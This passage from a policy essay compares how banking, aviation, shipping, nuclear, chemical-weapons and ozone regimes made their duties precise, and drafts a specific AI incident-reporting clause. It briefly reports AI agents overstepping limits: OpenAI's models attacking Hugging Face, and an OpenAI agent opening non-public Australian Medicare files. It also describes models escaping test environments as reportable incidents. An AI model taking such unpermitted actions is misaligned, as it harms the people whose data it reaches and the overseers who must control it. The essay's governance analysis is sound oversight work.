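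The American plan would also make the rules simpler. The largest banks currently do two sets of risk-based calculations, one of which uses internal models. RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026) summarises a proposal to remove those models for credit and operational risk (losses from causes such as fraud or failed systems), leaving a single calculation with standardised methods. This is close to what Haldane and Madouros recommended, but they also wanted a higher leverage ratio.

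Michelle Bowman, who led the work at the Federal Reserve, said that the changes would match requirements to risk more closely and that capital would remain "robust". Her predecessor, Michael Barr, voted against them and called them "unnecessary and unwise". He estimated that the eight largest banks would need about $60 billion less capital.

In November 2025, US regulators also loosened the simple backstop, easing the extra leverage requirement for the largest banks from April 2026. According to Reg Report's *Banking agencies ease leverage capital requirements for largest banks* (2025), they wanted the requirement to act as a backstop and not discourage low-risk activities. If the leverage ratio is a bank's tightest limit, even buying a safe government bond uses up scarce capital. The change reduces the banking groups' required capital by less than 2%, but American Banker's *Regulators finalize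 revised leverage rule for big banks* puts the reduction at 28% for some of their subsidiaries. Restrictions on the parent group generally prevent it from paying the freed capital out to shareholders.

### How the Committee grades its members

The Committee began assessing its members' rules in 2012. It monitors whether members adopt the standards on time, whether their rules match the Basel text, and whether banks' calculations give consistent results. To check whether a member's rules match the text, experts from other jurisdictions go through them section by section and estimate how much each departure changes banks' capital ratios. They give one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

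In December 2014 the Basel Committee graded the United States largely compliant overall with its capital standards and the EU materially non-compliant. One reason for the EU's grade was that it exempted banks' derivatives trades with many companies and pension funds from a capital charge. The Committee published the grade but could not impose a penalty, and the EU kept the main exemptions when it revised its rules in 2024.

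A country can get a good grade for copying the Basel text exactly while its banks' models still produce very different risk weights for the same borrower, so the Committee needs the shared-portfolio tests as well as the legal review.

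## How detail was added, compared across the regimes

The first international accord on bank capital set a minimum capital ratio of 8% from the start. By contrast, states banned the use of poison gas in war in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 but did not agree until 1993 on what to declare, above what weight, and by what date.

The measurable obligation here is the first duty or promise with a number or fixed date that an outsider could check, whether or not anyone did. The AI declarations start with the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which governments at the first AI summit agreed that frontier models could cause serious harm. Chemical and biological weapons have separate rows because their treaties developed so differently.

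| Case | First general text | First measurable obligation | Years between | What prompted it | Who writes the detail | How it changes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI declarations | Bletchley, 2023 | Company frameworks due by February 2025 (Seoul, 2024) | Under 1 | A second summit | Each company | No common procedure | Nobody named |
| EU code | AI Act, 2024 | Notice of models above 10²⁵ operations, 2024; incident deadlines, 2025 | 0–1 | The Act's own timetable | Independent experts, then companies | Reviews that the AI Office encourages | AI Office |
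| Company thresholds | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Sixfold safety buffer, 2023 | 0 | The company's choice | The company | Board approval | The company, with some outside review |
| Nuclear power | IAEA Statute, 1957 | Regular national reports, 1994 | 37 | Chernobyl | IAEA expert committees | Committees revise guides; states ratify treaty changes | National regulators; other states |
| Aviation | Chicago Convention, 1944 | First annexes, 1948 | 4 | Post-war air travel | ICAO expert groups | Council vote, unless most states disapprove | ICAO auditors |
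| Shipping | SOLAS, 1914 | Lifeboat places for all, 1914 | 0 | The *Titanic* | IMO committees; classification societies | Tacit acceptance | Flag and port states; IMO auditors |
| Chemical weapons | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Declarations and destruction dates, 1993 | 68 | End of the Cold War | Member states | Council recommendation; one objection sends it to a conference | OPCW inspectors |
| Biological weapons | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Destruction within nine months, 1972 | 47 | US renunciation in 1969 | Nobody | Ratification | Nobody |
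| Banking | Basel I, 1988 | 8% capital, 1988 | 0 | Fear of competition in lax rules | Basel Committee | Committee agreement, then national law | National supervisors |

The waiting times depend partly on the starting point. Aviation already had an international convention with technical annexes in 1919. Nuclear regulators had detailed advisory codes by 1979, fifteen years before states accepted a treaty duty to report on reactor safety.

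AI has been quick by this measure, but most of its first measurable promises were about documents, while the first ones for ships and banks limited the danger itself. Lifeboat places can save passengers and capital can absorb losses, but a company can publish a safety framework on time and still set a weak limit in it. Anthropic's sixfold buffer was an exception that addressed the danger directly, but the company later dropped it.

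### Accidents

An accident prompted the first measurable obligation in only two of the six older regimes in the table, nuclear power and shipping. Accidents matter more once a regime exists. Governments agreed on accident notification rules within five months of Chernobyl, on indicator lights for ferry doors 13 months after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, and on aircraft tracking 20 months after Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared. In each case, an agency with staff and a drafting procedure already existed.

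Many accidents have led to little new detail. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk did not lead to biological inspections, nor did Fukushima lead to an amendment of the nuclear safety treaty. The Paris Call came four months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and contained no risk limit. When detail does follow an accident, it may be too specific to that accident, as the ferry door lights were.

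### Annexes and guides

In aviation, shipping, chemical weapons and nuclear power, most of the detail is in annexes or guides. The EU likewise put much of its detail for frontier models in a code outside the AI Act. Banking has no treaty. The biological weapons treaty is the clearest exception, because it has no technical annex for such detail.

The rule for amending technical detail matters more than where the detail is kept. Amendments to shipping's technical rules stalled until tacit acceptance replaced express consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has annexes, but a single objection can block a fast update, as the Novichok dispute showed. Easy amendment doesn't guarantee speed. The IAEA can revise a guide without ratification, yet its new flood guide was still a draft fourteen years after Fukushima.

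### Expert bodies

In aviation, shipping, nuclear power and banking, standing groups of specialists maintain the detailed rules. They remember why a rule exists and can correct it without renegotiating the whole agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, specialists advise but governments decide, which allowed a dispute over a poisoning to delay changes to the treaty's list of chemicals.

The AI cases mostly lack such a body. Thirteen independent experts wrote the European code, but their job ended when they delivered it. Companies have their own experts, who can revise a policy within weeks but work for the company it restrains. Shipping's classification societies show that expertise doesn't ensure independence in the older regimes either.

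### Late checking

Checks on governments usually came long after the rules. ICAO's universal audits began 51 years after the first aviation annexes, and the Basel Committee began grading its members 24 years after Basel I. Mandatory IMO audits started in 2016, 102 years after the first SOLAS convention, although port inspectors had been boarding foreign ships long before that. The chemical treaty is the main exception, because it provided for inspectors from the start. The EU's enforcement powers also followed quickly, a year after the duties applied.

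A duty may be precise and still impossible to check, as governments found with oil tankers. From 1954 they limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) reports that discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit until 1978. Governments then required tankers to carry ballast, the seawater that steadies an empty ship, in separate tanks so that it would not mix with oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, but compliance was almost perfect.

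An inspector in port can see a ship's tanks but can't see a discharge in mid-ocean. Ports could also detain a tanker that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues stress this penalty, while the researchers they criticise give more credit to the visibility of the tanks. Their effects can't be separated in this case because both were introduced together.

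### The ozone treaties

In the Vienna Convention of 1985, states agreed to cooperate on research and take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer, but they set no reduction targets. Governments also passed a resolution that aimed for a protocol, by 1987 if possible, on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. They met that date with the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s.

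A tonne of one CFC does more damage than a tonne of another, so the Protocol gives each chemical an ozone-depleting potential, its effect per tonne compared with a gas called CFC-11. CFC-12 has a value of 1 and CFC-113 a value of 0.8. A country that used 10,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113 therefore had a weighted total of:

10,000 × 1 + 5,000 × 0.8 = 14,000

It had to get down to 7,000 but could choose how. For example, it could give up CFC-113 entirely, which saves 4,000, and use 3,000 tonnes less CFC-12.

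The Protocol also separates two kinds of change. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Tightening the target for a chemical already listed takes an adjustment, which binds every party without ratification and normally takes effect after six months. If the parties cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, they can vote, and a state that loses the vote has no right to opt out, unlike in shipping. In 1990 the parties turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996.

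Downs and colleagues doubt that the Protocol achieved as much as it seems to have. They cite economists who concluded that countries were ready to make the early cuts anyway, and they note that most of the reductions came before ratification. This is a fair objection to the first targets, though some companies may have cut early because they expected a treaty. The objection is weaker for the full phase-out, which required much deeper cuts. The Protocol also had advantages that AI frameworks lack, since substitutes for CFCs were being developed.

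The same two steps worked less well for the climate. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 only encouraged industrial countries to stabilise their emissions. The Kyoto Protocol added numerical limits for those countries in 1997, but the United States never ratified it.

### A framework convention for AI

A framework convention is a broad treaty that leaves detailed duties to later protocols. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose one for AI that aims to share the benefits, reduce global risks, and make legitimate decisions about future AI. They want an early protocol on public safety. A core group of countries could adopt it first, but it should eventually apply everywhere.

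The safety protocol could sort AI into four tiers. Low-risk systems would need no international rules. Higher-risk ones would need a licence based on common safety standards. Only a joint international laboratory would be allowed to develop very high-risk systems, and nobody would be allowed to develop extremely risky ones until adequate safety measures existed. A political council, a scientific commission, a standards agency and a body for settling disputes would support the scheme.

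The proposal gives each tier a clear consequence, which the Seoul and Paris texts do not, but the boundaries between its tiers are vague. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, point out that it defines the limit for the joint laboratory qualitatively, as a "tolerable" level of risk. A developer would know what happens to a very high-risk model but could not tell whether its own model counted as one.

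Most other treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review use training computation instead. Their thresholds for oversight range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would face oversight under some proposals but not others. Computation is also a less stable measure than ozone-depleting potential. A tonne of CFC-12 does about as much damage now as it did in 1987, but better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same computation each year. Some researchers therefore want to revise the threshold every couple of months, which is too often even for an adjustment procedure like the ozone regime's.

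According to Scholefield and colleagues, the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas make the more practical suggestion of listing the planned protocols in the convention itself, with dates for negotiating them, and setting out from the start how to verify compliance. Scholefield and colleagues cite the climate convention as an example of this kind of convention, but the ozone treaties better support setting dates. The Paris Call has no equivalent of the 1985 ozone resolution.

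### Demanding terms or wide membership

States may comply with a treaty because it requires little of them. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less but still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done otherwise.

An agreement can be precise but lack depth, meaning that it requires little change in behavior. SALT II, a US-Soviet agreement of 1979, set exact limits on missiles and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. An AI treaty could likewise set an exact capability limit far above anything developers expect to build.

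Downs and colleagues use a trade model to show why deep treaties need more enforcement. Two countries each start with a 100% tariff and agree to lower it. Each would gain by cheating while the other kept its promise, so each threatens to suspend the deal for a time if the other cheats. The threat works only if the cheater would lose at least as much from the suspension as it gained by cheating.

As tariff cuts get deeper, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deterring cheating takes a longer suspension. For example, if a country gains 8 by cheating and loses 4 for each year of suspension, a two-year suspension cancels the gain. If a deeper treaty raises the gain to 30 but the yearly loss only to 6, the suspension has to last five years. In the model, which also discounts future losses, a 5% tariff cut needs a suspension of two periods, and even a permanent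 breakdown can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the same pattern is plausible for AI, where a country that secretly ignored a pause might gain a large lead.

One way to get deeper terms is to admit only states likely to keep them. The EU's binding nuclear safety objective fits this idea. But Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether states have to choose between deep terms and wide membership.

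Countries excluded from a small group may also see no reason to follow rules they did not write. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, produced *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which cites a United Nations count of participation in seven major AI initiatives. Only seven of the UN's 193 members took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none.

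States may be able to avoid the choice by joining on modest terms and deepening the obligations later, as they did with the ozone treaties. Every UN member eventually ratified the Montreal Protocol, even though its parties had turned a 50% cut into a ban. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped pay their costs. Parties also restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed out.

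Those trade restrictions support part of Downs and colleagues' case, because members needed more than goodwill. Similarly, when governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it harder for a losing country to block a ruling or retaliation against it. Obligations can therefore deepen after states join, but enforcement probably has to become stronger too. The chemical weapons treaty shows that demanding terms are compatible with wide membership, since almost every state belongs to it and the largest holders destroyed their declared stocks.

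The AI declarations have not followed either route. Between Seoul and Paris they lost both detail and support.

### The limits of the comparison

Nuclear power, aviation, shipping and banking are natural examples partly because their regimes lasted. Precise agreements that failed get less attention. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s let countries convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. Downs and colleagues report that two American carriers weighed closer to 36,000 tons and that a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Agreements under eleven international fisheries commissions also had serious compliance problems, because governments saw little point in restraining their own fishermen while others ignored the rules. Including more such cases would make detail look less effective.

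Falling accident rates also don't show how much the rules achieved, because technology improved over the same decades and regulators often required equipment that companies had already begun to buy.

AI also changes faster than the technologies the older regimes cover. Regulators can write tanker rules on the assumption that basic ship design will be the same in 25 years. For AI, stable duties such as reporting incidents are therefore more suitable than fixed test scores.

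AI's lack of agreed units may be less permanent. Banking had no natural unit of risk before Basel I, so regulators invented risk weights. An AI measure would probably resemble those weights more than ozone-depleting potential, which is based on chemistry. Regulators would have to choose it partly by judgement, and companies would have an incentive to exploit it.

The small number of frontier developers should make inspection easier. Six companies signed the September 2026 accord with President Trump, whereas chemical inspectors choose among thousands of declared industrial sites. But this advantage shrinks when a developer publishes a model's weights.

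Rivalry between the United States and China is a serious obstacle, but the older cases suggest that rivals may still agree on some detail. The United States and the Soviet Union both agreed to report accidents during the Cold War, but they finished a chemical weapons treaty with intrusive inspections only as their rivalry ended. Governments today may likewise find it easier to agree on whom to notify after an AI incident than on who may inspect a laboratory.

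### Lessons without duties

The World Internet Conference tries to apply the experience of nuclear safety, climate, trade, public health, aviation and shipping to AI, and sensibly warns that AI governance "cannot simply replicate" existing institutions. The appendix to its paper lists 25 proposals, each with an expected result and a precedent, but none contains a numerical limit, a deadline or a test procedure.

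One proposal would let countries act together in an emergency, for example by halting the deployment of a model. It cites the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations as a precedent. Those regulations require a government to notify the organisation within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. They list four questions for making that assessment, including whether the event is unusual and whether it could spread across borders, and a government must generally notify if the answer to two of them is yes. The AI proposal adopts the idea of a rapid response but not the deadline or the questions. Similarly, a proposal for a shared classification of AI risks cites the nuclear event scale but does not define any levels.

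Some uses of these precedents also overlook the most important differences between regimes. The appendix cites the biological and chemical weapons treaties together as examples of cooperation and transparency review, although only the chemical treaty has inspectors. The World Internet Conference praises the IAEA's rigorous inspections in its discussion of nuclear safety, but those inspections are compulsory only under the agency's weapons safeguards.

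The proposal closest to a usable duty would require companies and research institutions to carry out standardised risk assessments and share the relevant information. It specifies who must act and roughly what they must do, but not which standard to use, when to report or whom to report to.

The appendix is more useful as an agenda for negotiators, because it matches each problem with an institution that has handled something similar. The main text also suggests that major economies recognise one another's test results in high-risk areas, which could spare developers from repeating tests in every market. Governments would first need a common measurement protocol. The World Internet Conference would leave binding obligations to a UN platform that might establish them "gradually" through conventions, and sets no date for the first convention.

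## Which AI requirements can be made specific now

Every number in a safety rule has to be researched, written and negotiated, and that work is worthwhile only if people use the rule often enough before it goes out of date. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the choice between rules and standards, Kaplow's term for principles, in economic terms. A rule usually takes more work to create, but a standard takes more work to use, because people have to interpret it before they act and a court or regulator has to apply it to what they did. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what a law requires if they can find out what that is without much effort or expense.

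In simplified form, a rule is worth writing when:

decisions per year × years before a rewrite × saving per decision > extra cost of writing the rule

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a test for whether a model needs extra safeguards before release costs €3 million more to write than a general principle. Each decision takes €200,000 of expert time under the principle and €50,000 under the test, so the test saves €150,000 per decision and recovers its extra cost after 20 decisions. If six developers each release five covered models a year, 20 decisions would take eight months. If the test is obsolete after six months, it will have saved only €2.25 million over 15 decisions, and the principle would have been cheaper.

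With three developers instead of six, the rule would take 16 months to break even. A small industry therefore weakens the case for precise rules, but the number of decisions made under a rule matters more than the number of companies it covers. A single developer may have to apply the definition of a reportable incident every time an agent does something odd, which could be hundreds of times a year.

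Rules become outdated sooner when technology changes fast, but they can still be worthwhile if they are cheap to revise. If an update costs €500,000, it pays for itself after four decisions, so even a test that lasts six months is worth updating if it is used for at least four decisions in that time. This is an economic reason to adopt amendment procedures like those in aviation and shipping.

When mistakes can cause severe harm, the result can depend on whether the rule or the principle leads to more of them. Suppose that wrongly clearing a dangerous model costs €1 billion, and that using the rule leads to one more such mistake per 1,000 decisions than expert judgement would. The expected loss is €1 million per decision, far more than the €150,000 saved, and the total loss grows each time the rule is used. But if the principle leads to the extra mistakes, perhaps because reckless developers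 interpret it for themselves, the rule saves €1.15 million per decision and pays for itself after three decisions.

### A retirement rule for pilots

*The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (Diver, 1983) compares three ways to decide when an airline pilot must stop flying. Regulators could ground every pilot at 60, ground anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident", or publish tables that combine age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and other measurements.

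He judges such rules by three qualities. A transparent rule uses words that everyone understands the same way. An accessible rule is easy to apply, and a congruent rule produces the results its author intended. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds healthy pilots and may let some dangerous ones fly. The "unreasonable risk" rule is congruent, but people will disagree about what it means. The tables may sort pilots accurately but are laborious to use.

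For AI models, a limit on training computation resembles the age limit, an "acceptable risk" standard resembles the second rule, and a full set of capability tests resembles the tables. Diver also warns that listing factors to consider adds little unless the rule defines and weights them. Ministers in Seoul listed factors for severe AI risks but did not weight them.

Diver expects precise rules to work best for harmful conduct that is easy to conceal, and for large numbers of similar cases. He expects sensible regulators to prefer flexible or intricate rules when mistakes would do very serious harm. An incident visible only in the developer's logs is easy to conceal, so a precise reporting rule makes sense. A decision to release a dangerous model is closer to the cases that call for flexible or intricate rules, because a mistake could do very serious harm.

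He also explains why declarations tend to be vague. The more people have to agree on a text, and the more their values differ, the harder it is to negotiate each precise line. Open-ended wording is especially attractive when a smaller group will fill in the detail later. The Paris Call is open-ended, but its signatories have not yet named such a group.

### Nine safety practices

Schuett and colleagues turn considerations like these into two sets of questions. The first set helps decide how specific a requirement should be. It covers whether regulators understand the risk, whether it is clear what conduct would reduce it, how much companies need legal certainty, and whether companies' interests match the public's. The second set helps decide whether lawmakers, regulators or standards bodies should add the detail. It covers each body's expertise and incentives, how quickly it can revise the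 rules, and whether a higher authority can supervise it.

They applied the questions to nine practices that the British government had listed before the first AI summit in 2023.

| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies on dangerous capabilities | General | Experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming (simulated attacks) | General | Best practices do not exist yet |
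| Reports on models and incidents | Quite specific | Regulators know fairly well what to ask for |
| Security, including model weights | In between | Security experts know a lot, but AI brings new kinds of attack |
| Channels for reporting vulnerabilities | Specific for ordinary software, looser for AI flaws | Software companies already run such schemes |
| Labels for AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Other fields have standards to adapt |
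| Research on AI risks | General | Experts disagree about priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | General | The best techniques keep changing |
| Checks on training data | General | The risks in datasets are poorly understood |

They call the framework "a rather coarse tool" and are unsure where many of the practices belong. A general requirement can still have substance. They think a law on company policies could be at least as specific as the Seoul commitments.

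Their overall advice is to start mostly with principles, supervise developers closely, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. Before releasing a system, a developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, and they would need the power to correct practices that breach the principles. As best practices emerge, more of the principles should become rules.

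American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction. It began with specific requirements and relied more on principles from the 1990s. The early requirements had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident, and critics considered them too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology. AI regulators started with less expertise than the companies.

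### Seven assumptions after two years

The advice dates from 2024 and depends on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues say that relying more heavily on rules might be better if any of them is wrong.

They assume that frontier risks are poorly understood and change quickly. This is still true of the size of the risks, but governments increasingly agree on what the risks are. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, finds the same four concerns in very different countries: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. The European code requires companies to consider nearly the same list. A stable list of risks is enough to decide what companies should report, but not how much risk is acceptable.

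The assumption that many safety practices are new is still true of testing, as METR's three estimates for one OpenAI model show, but no longer of incident reporting, for which the European code now sets deadlines in days.

Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices. Developers have the models, the money and many of the researchers. But by Schuett and colleagues' own account, METR, an outside organization, first devised the kind of policy that sets capability thresholds, and it also created the time horizon measure. Outsiders therefore seem capable of designing measurements, at least when companies give them access.

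Recent events support the assumption that developers' interests differ from the public's. Google published its Gemini report late, OpenAI did not assign the risk tiers it had promised, and Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. Companies have also held back models voluntarily, so their interests do not always conflict with safety. Schuett and colleagues admit that the assumption could favour either principles or rules, since a company might abuse a vague principle or find a loophole in a rule. In 2025 and 2026, companies and critics argued over what the reporting provisions required, which suggests that vague wording is the more pressing problem there.

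The fifth assumption, that regulators have limited expertise and information, still holds. The European AI Office has few evaluators, and the Commission learned of some incidents from the press.

The sixth assumption, that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules, is the weakest. It is plausible for safeguards, because a reviewer can find a flaw in a safety case without being able to design a better system. But it is doubtful for deadlines, since an official can write "five days" quickly but may need months and a court case to show that a report came with "undue delay". The AI Office has used its enforcement powers only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how well it judges safety arguments.

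Schuett and colleagues assume that large developers can handle legal uncertainty. So far these developers seem able to, and Meta even declined to sign the European code, which would have given it more certainty. The assumption would be less likely to hold for a small developer that reached the frontier.

Overall, the evidence still favours principles for judging safeguards. The evidence for applying them to reporting duties has weakened, and Schuett and colleagues already wanted those duties to be quite specific.

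### Replacing "timely information"

The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' version of the Paris Call recognises the value of sharing "timely information" on serious cyber and control incidents. It also mentions "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would include near misses. The draft below turns that wording into a duty that answers all eight questions.

| Question | Draft clause |
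|---|---|
| Whom does it bind, and when? | Every signatory developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The duty covers all its models during training, testing, internal use and release. |
| What must they do? | Report each incident in which a model enters a computer system, opens or changes non-public data, or leaves its test environment without permission; in which anyone steals or leaks model weights; or in which a model contributes to death or serious injury. |
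| How do they measure it? | Level 1: the effects stay inside the developer's systems. Level 2: they reach someone else's system or data, or weights leave the developer's control. Level 3: they include death, serious injury or the loss of an essential service. In doubt, the developer uses the higher level. |
| What is the limit? | Levels 2 and 3 require individual reports. Level 1 incidents go into a count every three months. |
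| By what deadline? | The first report is due 72 hours after any employee or contractor reasonably suspects an incident. The developer must check the logs of agents with internet access within 14 days of the activity, and the 72 hours start no later than the end of those 14 days. A fuller report follows within 30 days. |
| What evidence goes to whom? | The date, model, affected systems, known harm and response, with unknown items marked. The report goes to the lead authority, the owner of the affected system, and the government of the country where it is, whether or not that government signed. The developer keeps the logs for five years. |
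| Who checks, and what follows a failure? | The lead authority is the developer's home regulator if that country signed, or else one that the signatory governments assign. It may inspect logs and must publish the names of developers that report late. National law may add fines. |
| How does the text change? | Governments review it every year. Amendments take effect after six months unless a third of the signatory governments object. Each version has a number and date. |

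The computation threshold follows the GCSP article, which suggests a band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations as an international reference point. The article says South Korea and China use figures near the lower end, and that a draft bill in the US Congress proposes a similar threshold. The article also suggests combining the band with evidence of unusual capabilities and revising it as algorithms improve. The draft clause covers the whole developer rather than individual models, because someone who has just discovered an intrusion should not have to work out how much computation went into a particular model.

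The 72-hour figure comes from the same article, which says New York's RAISE Act uses about that period. GCSP also says that 72 hours would fit practice in aviation, nuclear power and public health, but the main international rules in these fields range from immediate notice of a nuclear accident to 30 days for a preliminary report on an air accident. For AI incidents, 72 hours is a reasonable compromise between warning others quickly and giving investigators time to learn something, and the yearly review could change it.

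The rule on lead authorities is needed because some developers, including OpenAI, signed the Call even though their governments did not. Without the rule, no signatory government would clearly be responsible for checking those developers' reports.

Diver suggests a way to test such a text before anyone adopts it. The drafters could give compliance staff at several companies the same 20 invented incidents and ask which they would report, at what level and by when. If the staff agreed with one another, that would show the clause is transparent, and if their answers matched the drafters' own, that would show it is congruent. The time each person took would show how accessible it is. If half the staff thought a brief escape inside the company's network was level 2, the drafters would need to rewrite that definition.

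### The Medicare files

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The case predates the Paris Call but is a useful test of the draft. If the agent had no permission to open the files, the incident was at least level 2 because the agent reached someone else's data.

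Whether the notice was late depends on when the reporting period starts. The table uses the latest possible dates for the incident (30 June) and its discovery (31 August), which are the most favorable to OpenAI.

| Wording of the deadline | Latest possible due date | Notice on 10 September |
|---|---|---|
| "Timely" | None | Open to argument |
| 72 hours after the incident | 3 July | At least 69 days late |
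| 72 hours after the company learns of it | 3 September | At least 7 days late |
| 15 days after the company learns of it | 15 September | On time only if it learned on or after 26 August |
| 72 hours after the company confirms it | Depends on the company | Possibly on time |
| The draft clause, with its 14-day log check | 17 July | At least 55 days late |

If the clock starts when the company learns of an incident, this notice would have missed a 72-hour deadline. It would also have missed the European code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches by at least five days. Starting the clock when the company confirms the incident makes the requirement much weaker, since OpenAI could have kept investigating until early September and still been on time.

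A deadline counted from the incident itself would be unfair to a company with no way of knowing about it, but one counted only from discovery would reward poor monitoring. The draft addresses both problems by giving the developer a fixed period in which to check its logs.

But the draft may be too strict on a developer that checked its logs carefully and still missed something. Agents can produce huge logs, and an intrusion may look like ordinary web traffic. A fairer version could start the clock at discovery if the developer's records show that it searched properly within the 14 days. Regulators would then have to define a proper search, perhaps by listing the events that monitoring software must flag, such as an agent opening a non-public file.

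The clause on recipients also matters because Australia is not on the Dutch list of signatories. A duty to inform only signatory governments would have left out the Australian government, whose data the agent had opened.

### Specific now

Incident reporting is the best candidate for precise rules. The rules would apply often, they would cover facts that are easy to hide, and mistakes in their wording would do fairly little harm. An unnecessary report takes some staff time, whereas a mistaken capability limit could lead to the release of a dangerous model or block a useful one.

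Developers may object that strict reporting duties encourage them to stay silent about incidents or avoid learning of them, especially when a report could be used against them in court. This is the best objection, and it is a reason for both the log checks and a separate confidential channel for near misses, like the one in aviation. Too many trivial reports are a smaller concern, because the draft requires only a count of level 1 incidents.

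Documentation requirements can be specific too. Schuett and colleagues think it is already fairly clear what governments should ask for. A rule could require the developer to publish a report on the day of release, stating which tests it ran, the conditions, the results, and who outside the company took part. It could also define the release date as the first day members of the public can use the model, which would have settled most of the argument about Google's late Gemini report.

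A company may fill in every section of a reporting template and still make poor decisions, and a fixed template may omit the risk that matters most for the next model. A short compulsory core with an open section for unusual findings would reduce these problems, but someone competent would still have to read the reports.

Access for outside evaluators is the third candidate. Schuett and colleagues want testing methods to stay general for now, but they think rules on access could be more specific. An access rule can specify when evaluators get the model, for how long, whether they may test it with its safeguards switched off, and which records they can see, without prescribing which tests they run.

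According to the GCSP article, a US executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The order focuses on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing. A fixed minimum would be more useful than "up to 30 days", because a developer could meet those terms by giving access for a single afternoon.

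The best objection to compulsory access is that every extra person who can use an unprotected model may leak or misuse it. A government could answer this by requiring the work to take place on the developer's own computers. A fixed period also makes users wait if a useful model is ready earlier, and it may still be too short, given that METR spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's research.

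### Specific once measurement improves

Capability limits should be made precise later, because they need test results that do not depend on who runs the test, and evaluators cannot yet produce them. Much of the difficulty is in elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do by giving it tools, better instructions or extra training. Schuett and colleagues note that the best elicitation method can vary a lot between models, and that a developer usually knows its own model best.

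Governments could decide in advance how reliable measurements must be before they adopt a limit. For example, they might adopt a limit on hacking ability once five independent teams have tested the same three models and all agree on which ones exceed it. This would give researchers a goal and make it harder for anyone to postpone the limit forever.

Supporters of shared limits think waiting is the bigger mistake. The campaign for red lines asked for agreement by the end of 2026, and the GCSP article argues that governments are already close enough to act on the four gravest risks. Models may become dangerous before testers agree on a perfect method, and banking supervisors set a minimum without waiting for a perfect method of their own.

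That is a strong argument for provisional limits that trigger more scrutiny. A framework could require outside testing before release for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or any that completes a stated share of hacking tasks, even if the measure is rough. If the measure is wrong, the result is an unnecessary test. The argument is weaker for a fixed line above which nobody may release a model, because blocking a safe model and allowing a dangerous one would both be serious mistakes.

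### General for longer

Whether safeguards are adequate will probably remain a matter of judgement for years, because it depends on the model, its users and the attackers, who adapt to whatever safeguard the developer chooses. Schuett and colleagues give the example of training models to refuse harmful requests. Much of this work had relied on feedback from human raters, but later research suggested that acting directly on the model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A rule requiring human feedback would have discouraged developers from using the newer method.

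Diver found a similar pattern in other fields, where licensing standards tend to be vaguer than prohibitions. An official deciding whether to grant a licence has to predict how something complicated will turn out, and predictions based on a simple rule are likely to be poor.

Critics can fairly object that "adequate" lets a developer approve its own work. Principles therefore need close supervision, without which Schuett and colleagues' approach would become self-regulation. The regulator should receive the safety case before release, have a fixed time to respond, and be able to refuse. Rules can specify these procedures precisely even though the standard of adequacy is imprecise.

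Some individual safeguards can also have exact rules. A rule could require a developer to test its shutdown mechanism every three months, record how long the shutdown took, and keep the mechanism independent of the model it controls. Security requirements fall between exact rules and general principles, as Schuett and colleagues conclude, because experts can describe the attacker a company should withstand more precisely than the best defence.

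The case for a light touch is strongest for safeguards, because a regulator that prescribes the wrong ones may delay useful products without making anyone safer. The G20's Carolina Principles ask governments to take that loss into account. The case is much weaker for incident reports. A notice to the Australian government in early September would not have delayed any product, and it would have given officials at least a week more to protect patients' data. Supporters of shared limits, close oversight and a light touch could all accept the same rule on incident reports.

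### Who could write the tests

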